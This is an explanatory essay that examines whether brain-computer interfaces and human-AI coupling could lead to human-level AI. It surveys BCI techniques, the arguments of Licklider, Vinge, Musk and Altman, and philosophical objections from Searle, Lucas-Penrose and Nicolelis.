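# Brain-Computer Interfaces and Human-AI Coupling as a Route to Human-Level AI

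## What the question asks

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or both. Doctors and engineers have developed BCIs mainly for people who cannot move, speak, see or hear. Some technologists think that joining human brains to computers could also bring about human-level artificial intelligence (AI), or something better, sooner or more safely than machines could on their own. Other people doubt that digital machines will ever match human intelligence. Still others think that joining brains to computers is a detour, because nobody could make it work without already having human-level AI.

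Much of this dispute depends on evidence about electrodes, computers and people at work. Some of it arises because writers use "AI", "interface" and "route" to mean quite different things.

### How a brain-computer interface works

*Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, traces the earliest BCI-like system to 1964, when Grey Walter worked with a patient who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. The patient used signals from those electrodes to change slides on a screen. Jacques Vidal coined the term "brain-computer interface" in 1973.

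Definitions have widened since then. BNCI Horizon 2020, a European research project, set out four earlier conditions: the device must measure brain activity directly, give the user feedback, work online, and respond to something the user does on purpose. All four concern reading from the brain. The BCI Society's current definition, which *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) also uses, allows a system to write to the brain as well, by stimulating it to create useful inputs. Writing is optional under this definition, and a device that only writes would not qualify. Specialists usually classify deep brain stimulators separately; these send pulses into the brain to calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Writing matters a great deal for arguments about joining minds to machines, because a read-only device can carry a person's wishes to a computer, but the computer's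 results still have to come back through the eyes and ears.

What a BCI can read depends largely on where its sensor sits. Jain and colleagues compare the main methods roughly as follows.

| Method | Position of the sensor | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | On the scalp | Electrical activity | Low | High |
| Magnetoencephalography | Outside the head | Magnetic fields | Medium | High |
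| Near-infrared spectroscopy | On the scalp | Blood oxygen | Low | Low |
| Functional MRI | Outside the head, in a scanner | Blood oxygen | Medium | Low |
| Electrocorticography | On the brain's surface, under the skull | Electrical activity | High | High |
| Intracortical electrodes | In the brain tissue | Electrical activity | High | High |

Scalp electrodes locate activity only to within a few centimetres, while an electrode in the tissue can pick up a single nerve cell. Functional MRI follows blood flow, which peaks three to six seconds after the nerve cells fire. Implanted sensors have roughly a hundred times the signal-to-noise ratio of scalp EEG, but they require surgery. *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy* (Swetlitz, Rai and Tong) reports that the number of people with implants is still only in the hundreds.

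Every system turns signals into commands in much the same way. Software cleans the recording and measures features that vary with what the user wants, such as the strength of a brain rhythm or the firing rate of a single neuron. An algorithm then translates these features into a command. Measurement and translation together make up the decoder. The user sees the result and adjusts, completing a feedback loop.

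A brain-computer interface can work with little information about the user's thoughts. In one long-standing design, which needs only scalp electrodes, the user attends to one letter in a grid whose rows and columns flash in rapid succession. About 300 milliseconds after a row or column containing that letter flashes, the EEG shows a small positive bump. The computer finds the row and the column that produced bumps and types the letter where they cross. Wolpaw (2013), in *Brain–computer interfaces*, put this method's speed at up to several words a minute.

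*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a much richer case, a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and badly slurred his speech. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network converts the activity at the electrodes into a probability for each English phoneme, or unit of sound, every 80 milliseconds. A language model then picks the most likely string of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. Separate decoders let him move and click a cursor by imagining hand movements. He has used the system at home for nearly two years, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute. The software helps determine his sentences, because the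 nerve signals narrow down the sounds and the language model uses the statistics of English to help choose the words.

Wolpaw described a BCI as an interaction between two adaptive controllers, which makes using one a skill that user and machine acquire together. He argued against describing it as mind-reading. The user learns to produce signals that the system can measure, and the system keeps adapting its translation to the signals the user can produce. If practice lets someone vary a brain rhythm over a wider range, for instance, a good algorithm will use the extra range to move the cursor faster or more precisely.

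Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who had lost all feeling in his hands after a diving accident. A force sensor in a motorised brace measured his grip, and small currents in the touch area of his cortex let him feel it, mostly in the pads of the thumb and index finger. Surgeons had implanted three arrays there for this purpose, but two evoked no sensation. Conveying pressure on a thumb is also far from conveying a fact or a line of reasoning. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) notes that speech implants still only read. It also warns that much of the evidence on BCIs comes from single participants or very small groups, and treats such results as proof of concept.

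### Degrees of coupling

Human-AI coupling is any arrangement in which a person and an AI system work on one task in a continuing loop, with or without an implant. It is one form of intelligence amplification, which means using tools, interfaces or changes to the brain to increase what a person can do mentally.

At the loose end of human-AI coupling, a person types a question to a chatbot, reads the answer, thinks about it and types again. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) groups such arrangements under "AI advisors" and describes them as the next step after satellite navigation and the internet. Its examples include systems that help doctors diagnose patients and "robo-advisors" that help people plan their finances.

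The loop is tighter when the AI system follows the work as it happens. A programmer and a coding assistant may edit the same file, each responding to the other's changes within seconds. Erler and Müller discuss a more intrusive proposal, an advisor that would constantly monitor a person's body, mental states and surroundings and warn of likely bias in a decision. They think this would probably require some kind of BCI.

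An implant can connect a person to an AI system without a screen or keyboard. In the trial by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a decoder read from the motor cortex whether the man meant to open or close his hand. When that signal drove the brace directly, he squeezed objects too hard or too softly. The researchers therefore added a second AI system, trained by trial and reward, that adjusted the force of his grip from moment to moment while he still decided when to grasp.

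An exocortex would go further than this. It is a hypothetical external system joined to the brain so closely that it works as a further part of it. Nobody has built one. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions implants for perfect recall and fast arithmetic, which give some idea of what people hope for. Erler and Müller distinguish tools that only help a person get a result from enhancements in a stricter sense, which change how the person functions. A calculator is not an enhancement in this sense, because it gives a person the right product without making them any better at mathematics. An exocortex would have to be one, whereas most AI systems that people use today are closer to the calculator.

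These degrees do not correspond neatly to how near the sensor is to the brain. Erler and Müller describe an EEG headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that sends teachers data on how attentive their pupils are. The headband measures brain activity, but the pupil's thinking is much less entangled with a machine than that of the programmer, who uses only a keyboard.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

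Human-level AI is a machine that can do the range of mental work that people can do, without human help. Published definitions vary, but the condition "without human help", taken literally, rules out any person with a brain implant, however capable the combination is.

Erler and Müller quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom deliberately leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, so a person with a good enough exocortex could be one without being an AI.

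Many writers on BCIs argue about superintelligence and say little about human-level AI, because a person joined to a machine already has every human ability. They ask instead how far above human level the pair can get. A machine on its own has to acquire those abilities from nothing, which is a different problem, so an argument against implants as a path to superintelligence does not settle whether they could help anyone build human-level AI.

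### Three meanings of "route"

People who call coupling a route to human-level AI may mean that the coupled system is itself the human-level AI. A reader in the discussion under *SRG 4* took roughly this view, arguing that AI alone will have large gaps in several kinds of thinking. A human and an AI together, the reader argued, don't fall below human level in any field, because the person fills those gaps. Another participant objected that most of the "superintelligence" would then come from the AI, not the people. That objection is hard to answer without measuring what each contributes.

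People may instead mean that coupling helps them build human-level AI in machines. For example, engineers could record volunteers' brain activity as they solve problems, then use the recordings to train a machine that solves such problems with nobody attached. Coupling would be used only to develop the machine. This sense also includes researchers who design better AI because they work closely with current AI, even if they have no implants.

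Or they may mean that coupling gives people the benefits they want from human-level AI without anyone having to build autonomous AI. If a doctor with a diagnostic system finds the right disease as reliably as an autonomous machine doctor would, the patient is no worse off without the machine doctor. The same reader commenting under *SRG 4* added the safety argument that organisations of people and limited AI could keep AI development under control. On this view, coupling is an alternative to human-level AI, and a person can favour it while believing that autonomous AI is possible.

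The three claims need different evidence. Whether a person coupled with an AI counts as human-level AI depends partly on how the term is defined. Whether coupling helps to build human-level AI depends on what brain recordings and AI-assisted researchers add to ordinary engineering. Whether coupling can replace autonomous AI depends on how well people and AI perform together, and on whether anyone would refrain from building autonomous AI.

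### The positions and the question of replacement

Supporters of coupling believe that people joined to machines can reach or exceed human-level intelligence sooner, or more safely, than machines alone. They usually count the person and machine together as the intelligent system, and often also believe that this pairing makes autonomous AI unnecessary.

A different group holds that digital hardware can never match human intelligence. Digital hardware computes by stepping through discrete states, as the great majority of current AI chips do. If the claim is true, coupling cannot help anyone build human-level AI on such hardware. But the claim is only about machines on their own, so a person joined to a digital machine might still outperform either one alone.

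Those who see coupling as a detour hold that an interface good enough to matter would itself need human-level AI to work. They therefore deny that a human-AI pair could reach human level first, or that implants could be used to build human-level AI. *SRG 4* reports a related but different view from Bostrom, who judged BCIs unlikely to produce superintelligence because they carry health risks, the senses are already hard to compete with, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. These objections don't apply to the doctor using a diagnostic system on a screen.

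The question underlying all three positions is whether machines will take over work or decisions so fully that people are no longer needed for them. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has made this threat of replacement the main reason for coupling. According to Erler and Müller, he reasons that progress in AI will eventually make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear.

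The merger would have to produce synergy as well as augmentation. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it, while synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Someone who multiplies large numbers with a calculator shows augmentation without synergy, because the calculator would give the same product whoever pressed the keys. An employer who wanted only the products would therefore have no reason to keep a person skilled at multiplication.

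## The case for joining people and machines

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) argued that people and computers should think together, four years before Grey Walter's patient changed slides with brain signals. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. He hoped that brains and computers would form an equally close partnership before many years had passed, and that it would think in ways no human brain ever had. He had in mind external equipment rather than implants, including a surface on which a person and a computer could both draw, a wall display for teams, and a machine that could recognise about 2,000 spoken words.

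Licklider contrasted this partnership with two existing arrangements. In one, a machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a job completely, fail, and leave people to do the rest. He did not count this as symbiosis, because the people are mostly there to help the machine.

### Getting ready to think

His evidence was a record he kept of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time getting ready to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but each experimenter had measured the ratio of speech to noise differently. He spent several hours converting their figures, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He also noticed, with some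 embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

Licklider admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. But if preparation did take 85 per cent of his time, a computer that did all of it instantly would let him fit between six and seven times as much thinking into the same hours (1 divided by 0.15). After that, a faster computer would save him no more time, because the remaining 15 per cent was his own thinking, though it might let him try problems he had avoided. His record of how he spent his time cannot establish whether a machine might one day do that thinking too.

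Licklider expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely events, which he considered important because there are so many possible ones that their combined probability is often large. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and work out the statistics behind decisions. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

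The interface was much of what kept people and computers from working closely together. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer of the time. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive twenty feet of printed numbers the following week. The computer would need only five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, but by then the battle would be over. Licklider thought the gap between human and computer languages might be the worst obstacle, because people give one another goals, whereas programmers had to spell out every step for a computer. Anyone who asks a chatbot to plan a journey is now giving a computer a goal, so engineers have removed a good part of that obstacle without using a brain-computer interface.

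He also conceded that the partnership might not last, since he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. He also qualified his claim that people would set the goals, adding "at least in the early years".

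### Amplification as the easier road

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, went further, suggesting that coupling people with machines might produce an intellect greater than any human's. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways technology might produce such an intellect, two of which involve coupling. Large computer networks might become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, or interfaces might become so intimate that users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Alternatively, computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such an intellect appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

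Vinge called the routes that run through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and described them as "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. Someone improving on a person can leave most of human intelligence unexplained, while an AI developer has to work out what it consists of and then build all of it. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

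Most of the projects he proposed needed no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted decision software that took guidance from its users as well as giving them answers. He also wanted displays that would let people apply their intuition to problems programmers usually left to machines, such as finding the highest point on a surface with many dimensions.

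He was much more cautious about connecting brains directly to computers. A slow link seemed feasible to him because people learn so flexibly that surgeons might not have to choose the exact neurons, and he thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He doubted that inserting a grid of receivers into a fully developed brain would work, and suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the connection.

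This weakens the claim that amplification is easier, at least for implants. A person is an excellent starting point for building something more intelligent, but may still be hard to improve. The argument is stronger for workstations and networks, which leave the brain as it is.

Vinge had also hoped to conclude that amplification was safer than AI, but found that he could not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than people, who evolved to be competitive over millions of years. Those who favour coupling on safety grounds rarely mention that possibility.

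### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of joining people and machines on safety grounds. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He gave a much fuller account to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*.

1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody can stop people from building it.
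2. People send information out very slowly, for instance by moving two thumbs on a phone.
3. An AI that finds people too slow to talk to will simply go ahead without them.
4. An AI that is separate from people, and far more intelligent, may have aims that are bad for them.
5. A much faster link would join an AI so closely to a person's brain that it became a further layer of the self.
6. If billions of people had such a layer, they would make decisions about the future collectively, and no one person or machine could easily dominate the rest.

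The complaint about slowness rests on a view Musk described to Urban, that speaking and typing are forms of compression. In his account, a speaker squeezes concepts into a few words, the listener has to unpack them while guessing at the speaker's state of mind, and much is lost. He gave the example of a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture clearly but would need a great many words to describe even roughly.

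Musk expects a digital "tertiary layer" to feel as much a part of a person as the limbic system, which produces hunger and fear, and the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that does most deliberate thinking. People experience both of these brain parts as themselves, so when the limbic system produces hunger, they say "I'm hungry". In the same way, Musk expects that someone whose AI had solved a problem would think "I've got it". Urban admitted that he understood this idea one night and lost it the next day, when he tried to explain it to a friend.

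Several of these steps are open to question. Licklider faced the same mismatch in speed in 1960, when computers were too fast and too expensive to wait for one person to think. He proposed sharing each computer among many users, so that it could work for one while another was thinking. Companies now run chatbots this way for millions of people at once. A slow user therefore gives an AI no reason to act independently unless it already has goals of its own.

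It is also doubtful that a fast link would create a shared self. An AI may need a fast link to feel like part of a person, but two computers on a fast network are still separate computers. Even parts of the same person can conflict. Wait But Why gives the example of someone eating a ninth sweet in a row because the limbic system's craving overrides the cortex's planning, although the two have been connected since before birth. If an AI layer were far more capable than the cortex, the person might well lose such conflicts with it.

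Urban raised a related objection with Musk, that even with a whole-brain interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a brain. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but he defended it as "directionally correct" and saw no better direction.

Musk also did not want anyone to take digital superintelligence too far before a merged interface existed. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be able to use one in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*, in MIT Technology Review, replied that it was not going to happen. In late 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Neuralink was still testing its implants in clinical studies, mainly to help paralysed people use computers.

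Musk assumes that machines will reach human level, and go well past it, on their own, and he proposes coupling as a way to live with the result. Vinge, by contrast, thought that coupling might reach that point before machines did on their own.

### The argument in 2026

Musk gave a slightly different version in a September 2026 interview with the finance channel of Chinese state television. According to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每经网, he said human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. At 100 bits per second, a person would need more than 300 years to send a trillion bits. Musk said that for an AI communicating at computer speeds, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

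He added that this would be true even of an AI that wanted to serve people, and that any technology for faster communication would improve alignment, the match between what an AI does and what people want. In 2017 he had feared that a slow link would leave people facing an AI that might turn on them. The newer argument is easier to accept because it doesn't require a hostile AI, though it still depends on the missing information being important. According to a longer Chinese account, *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), which a user uploaded to 凤凰网, Musk concedes that present devices are still very far from the rates he wants.

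On 30 October Musk was more optimistic, writing in posts on X reproduced by NDTV Profit that Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, would "in a few years" send information out far faster than anyone can speak or type. The man with ALS whom Card and colleagues studied, who used a different implant, communicated much more slowly than people do in ordinary conversation. Musk's forecast also covers only output from the brain. For input, he pointed to a second product, Blindsight, which is meant to give sight to blind people by stimulating the brain. He said it was ready from an engineering standpoint and waiting for regulators.

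Ten days earlier, the biographer Walter Isaacson had published a conversation in which Musk sounded much less hopeful about human control. According to a loose Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that people would be unable to give binding orders to an AI thousands or millions of times more capable than they are. He compared them to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people mostly leave alone. As a safeguard, he recommended building AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe, so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping. If he is right, such an AI would be safe whether or not anyone had an implant.

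### Merging to avoid a conflict

Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, also favoured merging, but for reasons that have little to do with bandwidth. His 2017 blog post *The Merge* argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, people would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

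Altman thought a merge could mean putting electrodes in people's brains or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These are odd examples for a supporter to choose, because in each of them the machine influences the person, and Altman complained that he found the influence very hard to resist. People could become much more closely coupled to machines in this way without gaining any control over them.

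He has since co-founded a BCI company, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. Its stated long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability ...", using interfaces that connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, reported that the company had raised $252 million in its first funding round, from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI explained its decision to invest in *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026), arguing that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that BCIs will offer a natural way to interact with AI. It also expects the interfaces to rely heavily on AI to interpret people's intentions from limited, noisy signals.

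Merge Labs' founders described their first line of research in interviews for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Implanted electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres through the brain and pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but a cube of cortex that size still contains dozens of neurons, so ultrasound alone gives a blurred picture. Merge Labs wants to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound can also change what neurons do, so the same approach might one day write to the brain as well as read from it. The first device might rest on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might sit outside the head.

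Most of this is not yet ready for medical use. The founders have not explained how the proteins would get into the brain, though Core Memory presumes that they would use gene therapy. No current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years, and the company plans to begin with medical trials.

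Blania started the company because he thought that very capable AI may be close and that people will need a way to use it to become more imaginative and creative and to understand more. He considers a device that does this as important as artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI). His argument depends only on what people would gain from AI.

Other supporters want to add computing capacity to the brain. Deblina Sarkar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is developing tiny electronic devices that reach the brain without surgery. MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* presents them as possible "synthetic electronic neurons" that could eventually compute alongside the brain's own cells.

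The inventor Ray Kurzweil projects in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that humans and machines will merge by 2045, according to R&D World. He has said he expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold" by then. If the biological brain stays much as it is, nearly all of that increase has to come from machines. Assuming intelligence can simply be added up, the brain would supply about one millionth of the total, which makes it hard to see what the person would still contribute.

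### What people supply and what holds the pair back

Supporters of coupling often treat two separate premises as one. The first is that people supply something machines lack, such as creativity, goals or judgement. The second is that the interface limits what people and machines can do together, so a faster link would make the pair more capable.

The claim that human help improves an AI's work is independent of the claim that slow interfaces hold people back. An architect might need only one spoken sentence to give a design program an idea it would never have found, so a faster link would hardly help. A slow interface does hold back a paralysed person who wants to write an email, but that is no evidence that an AI would do better work with the person's help.

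How fast the link needs to be depends on what the person contributes. A person might spend perhaps a week choosing one of eight plans, but the choice is only three bits, which would take three hundredths of a second to send at Musk's figure of 100 bits per second. If people mainly contribute goals and judgement, the existing links look fast enough. Musk could reply that human goals are complicated, and that an AI given only a short instruction has to guess the rest. That is a fair point, but people often discover what they wanted only when they see a result they dislike, and a faster link cannot send what they have not yet worked out. The case for implants is stronger if people mainly contribute things that words convey badly, such as the picture of the bouquet.

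The supporters differ a good deal over which premise they assert.

| Supporter | Do people supply something machines lack? | Does the interface hold the pair back? |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider | Yes, for the time being: goals, hypotheses, evaluation, rare cases | Yes, mainly because of programming languages and poor displays and controls |
| Vinge | Yes: intuition, and abilities that nobody yet knows how to build | Yes, but better software and networks may be enough |
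| Musk | Hardly: people supply the will, and a safeguard | Yes, and most of his argument depends on it |
| Altman in 2017 | He argues from conflict instead | He argues from conflict instead |
| OpenAI on Merge Labs | It stresses what people gain from AI | Yes |

The reader in the *SRG 4* discussion who thought that people fill the gaps in AI's abilities could be right even if nobody ever built a better implant, because that claim depends only on the premise about what people supply.

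Musk puts the most weight on bandwidth and expects the least of human ability. In his conversation with Isaacson, as 虎嗅网 renders it, he said that AI and robots would outdo individual people at everything, including the quality of their decisions. He wants people to supply the will. He told Urban that linking AI to the wills of a large number of people would lead to an outcome that a large number of people want. Licklider had also left the goals to people, but he was describing the limits of the machines of 1960, whereas Musk thinks machines ought not to set goals by themselves. An AI that ignored human wishes might be just as capable, and people would have good reason to fear it.

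In December 2026, Musk suggested to the journalist Liel Leibovitz that people could also act as a safeguard in case digital intelligence proved less robust than expected, because they cope so well with conditions on Earth, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reported. In a Chinese version of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he adds that people would still be needed for this even if technology greatly increased their intelligence. But a safeguard has to keep working when the main system fails, and people who had come to rely on an AI as a layer of their own minds might be the least able to manage without it.

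## The claim that digital hardware cannot produce human-like intelligence

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, has spent much of his career connecting brains to machines, but he thinks machines will never outdo people, whereas Musk assumes they will. He developed the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paraplegic man used to make the opening kick of the 2014 football World Cup, and he gave rats implants that let them sense infrared light. In 2015 he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel published *The Relativistic Brain*, which argues that no Turing machine can simulate a brain.

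A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. Real digital computers are much faster, but a Turing machine could compute anything they can, given enough time. If Nicolelis and Cicurel are right, making digital computers larger and faster will not help them produce human-like intelligence.

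Other writers reach similar conclusions for quite different reasons. An argument from any of these conclusions to the view that people should join themselves to machines requires five claims.

1. Human intelligence depends on some property of brains.
2. Digital hardware cannot have that property or reproduce its effects.
3. The property affects what people can do, and not only what they experience.
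4. A person joined to a machine supplies the property.
5. No other artificial hardware could supply it.

Claims 1 to 3 would rule out human-level AI on digital hardware, and claims 4 and 5 would then make coupling the only way to reach human-level AI. Hardly anyone defends all five, and some of the best-known arguments against machine minds are not about what machines can do.

### Understanding and performance

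The philosopher John Searle separates three questions: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the brain. He thinks the mind is definitely not a program, because a program only has rules for handling symbols by their shape, whereas a thought is about something.

Searle illustrated his argument in 1980 with the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes, copies out the answers the book prescribes and passes them back. The people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules would understand nothing either.

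Many critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, whose cameras would connect its symbols to the world, but Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols. He gave a similar answer to the proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one. He argued that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, simulated neurons would copy the pattern of firing but not the "causal powers" of real ones, the physical capacities by which brains produce minds.

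The comparison with rain is weaker than it looks. A simulated storm produces no water, but a simulated calculator produces sums as correct as any other calculator's. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like the water or the sums. Human-level AI doesn't depend on the answer, though, because Searle grants that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it could replace a clerk who answers letters in Chinese.

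In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, and in particular on how a living body constantly regulates and renews itself. A computer would then have no experiences, whatever program it ran. But Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and warns against assuming that they go together. If he is right, a machine that feels nothing might still do every kind of mental work that people do.

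Someone could still argue that people need consciousness for certain tasks. They would have to name those tasks and show that an unconscious machine fails at them.

### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) tried to identify something that minds can do and machines cannot. He began with a result about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer that generates theorems of arithmetic amounts to such a system.

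For any such system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false. Lucas reasoned that a consistent system cannot prove something false, so the formula is unprovable. Since that is what the formula states, it is true.

A person can follow this reasoning and see that the formula is true, while a machine confined to the system cannot prove it. Lucas concluded that the mind is not that machine. Adding the formula to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged system has an unprovable formula of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas were right, nobody could build a machine with all the mental abilities of a human, even in principle.

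The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in the 1990s. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out his version in steps. Suppose some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning it proves only truths, so F must be sound too. Then F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is also sound, so I can see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel formula, so F cannot have captured all my reasoning.

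The weak step is "I know that my reasoning is sound". Gödel's proof shows only that if a system is consistent, its formula is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement about itself. To conclude that the formula is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians can be confident about small systems, but nobody can check a system as complicated as a human mind, and people often contradict themselves. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If human reasoning is such a system, people cannot prove their own consistency either. Gödel did not think that his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind.

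In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a parallel, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. This is no reason to think that other people's minds are of a higher kind than his.

Most logicians reject the argument, and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". The note also distinguishes it from the idea, which Penrose developed with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, that the brain acts as a quantum computer. A Turing machine can simulate a standard quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly, so to put the brain beyond digital machines, Penrose also needs undiscovered physics that no algorithm can reproduce.

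Syropoulos (2009), in *Can we debug the Universe?*, uses Fermat's last theorem as a more concrete example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A machine that tried every combination would never finish, yet Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995. Syropoulos takes this as evidence that minds can do things no Turing machine can. But the example compares two different methods. Wiles wrote a finite proof instead of checking every combination, and a machine can also search through finite proofs, checking each one mechanically.

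Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would show very little about how well machines could do practical work. For each machine, it identifies a peculiar formula that the machine cannot prove, but a machine with that one limitation might still design bridges and diagnose illnesses better than anyone. Supporters of coupling also cannot easily cite Lucas, because he allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own.

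### Nicolelis's case

Nicolelis relies more on biology. "The brain is not a mechanism; it's an organism," he told the journalist Kathleen Miles in 2015. Nobody designed the brain, and it evolved through a long series of accidents that nobody could repeat, so he infers that engineers cannot reverse-engineer it.

He is surely right about the history, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody designed the kidney either, yet dialysis machines filter blood. Engineers also no longer need a blueprint of intelligence to make progress. They design a process that trains a neural network on data, and the network acquires abilities they could not have written down as rules.

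Nicolelis also objects to how people use the Church-Turing thesis. Roughly, the thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following step-by-step instructions. Nicolelis is right that this does not show every natural process to be computable, but he still has to identify a process in the brain that is not computable. In the interview with Miles, he compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, and pointed out that nobody can predict second by second what he will search for online. But a process can be both unpredictable and computable. For example, a digital computer can run a simple set of weather equations in which a tiny change in the starting values completely changes the results. A machine could also be as intelligent as Nicolelis without typing the same searches.

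Two of his other remarks are less convincing now. He said that a computer always gives the same answer in the same situation, but chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. He also said that computers would write without metaphors, double meanings or irony, which can no longer safely be said of the AI systems of 2026.

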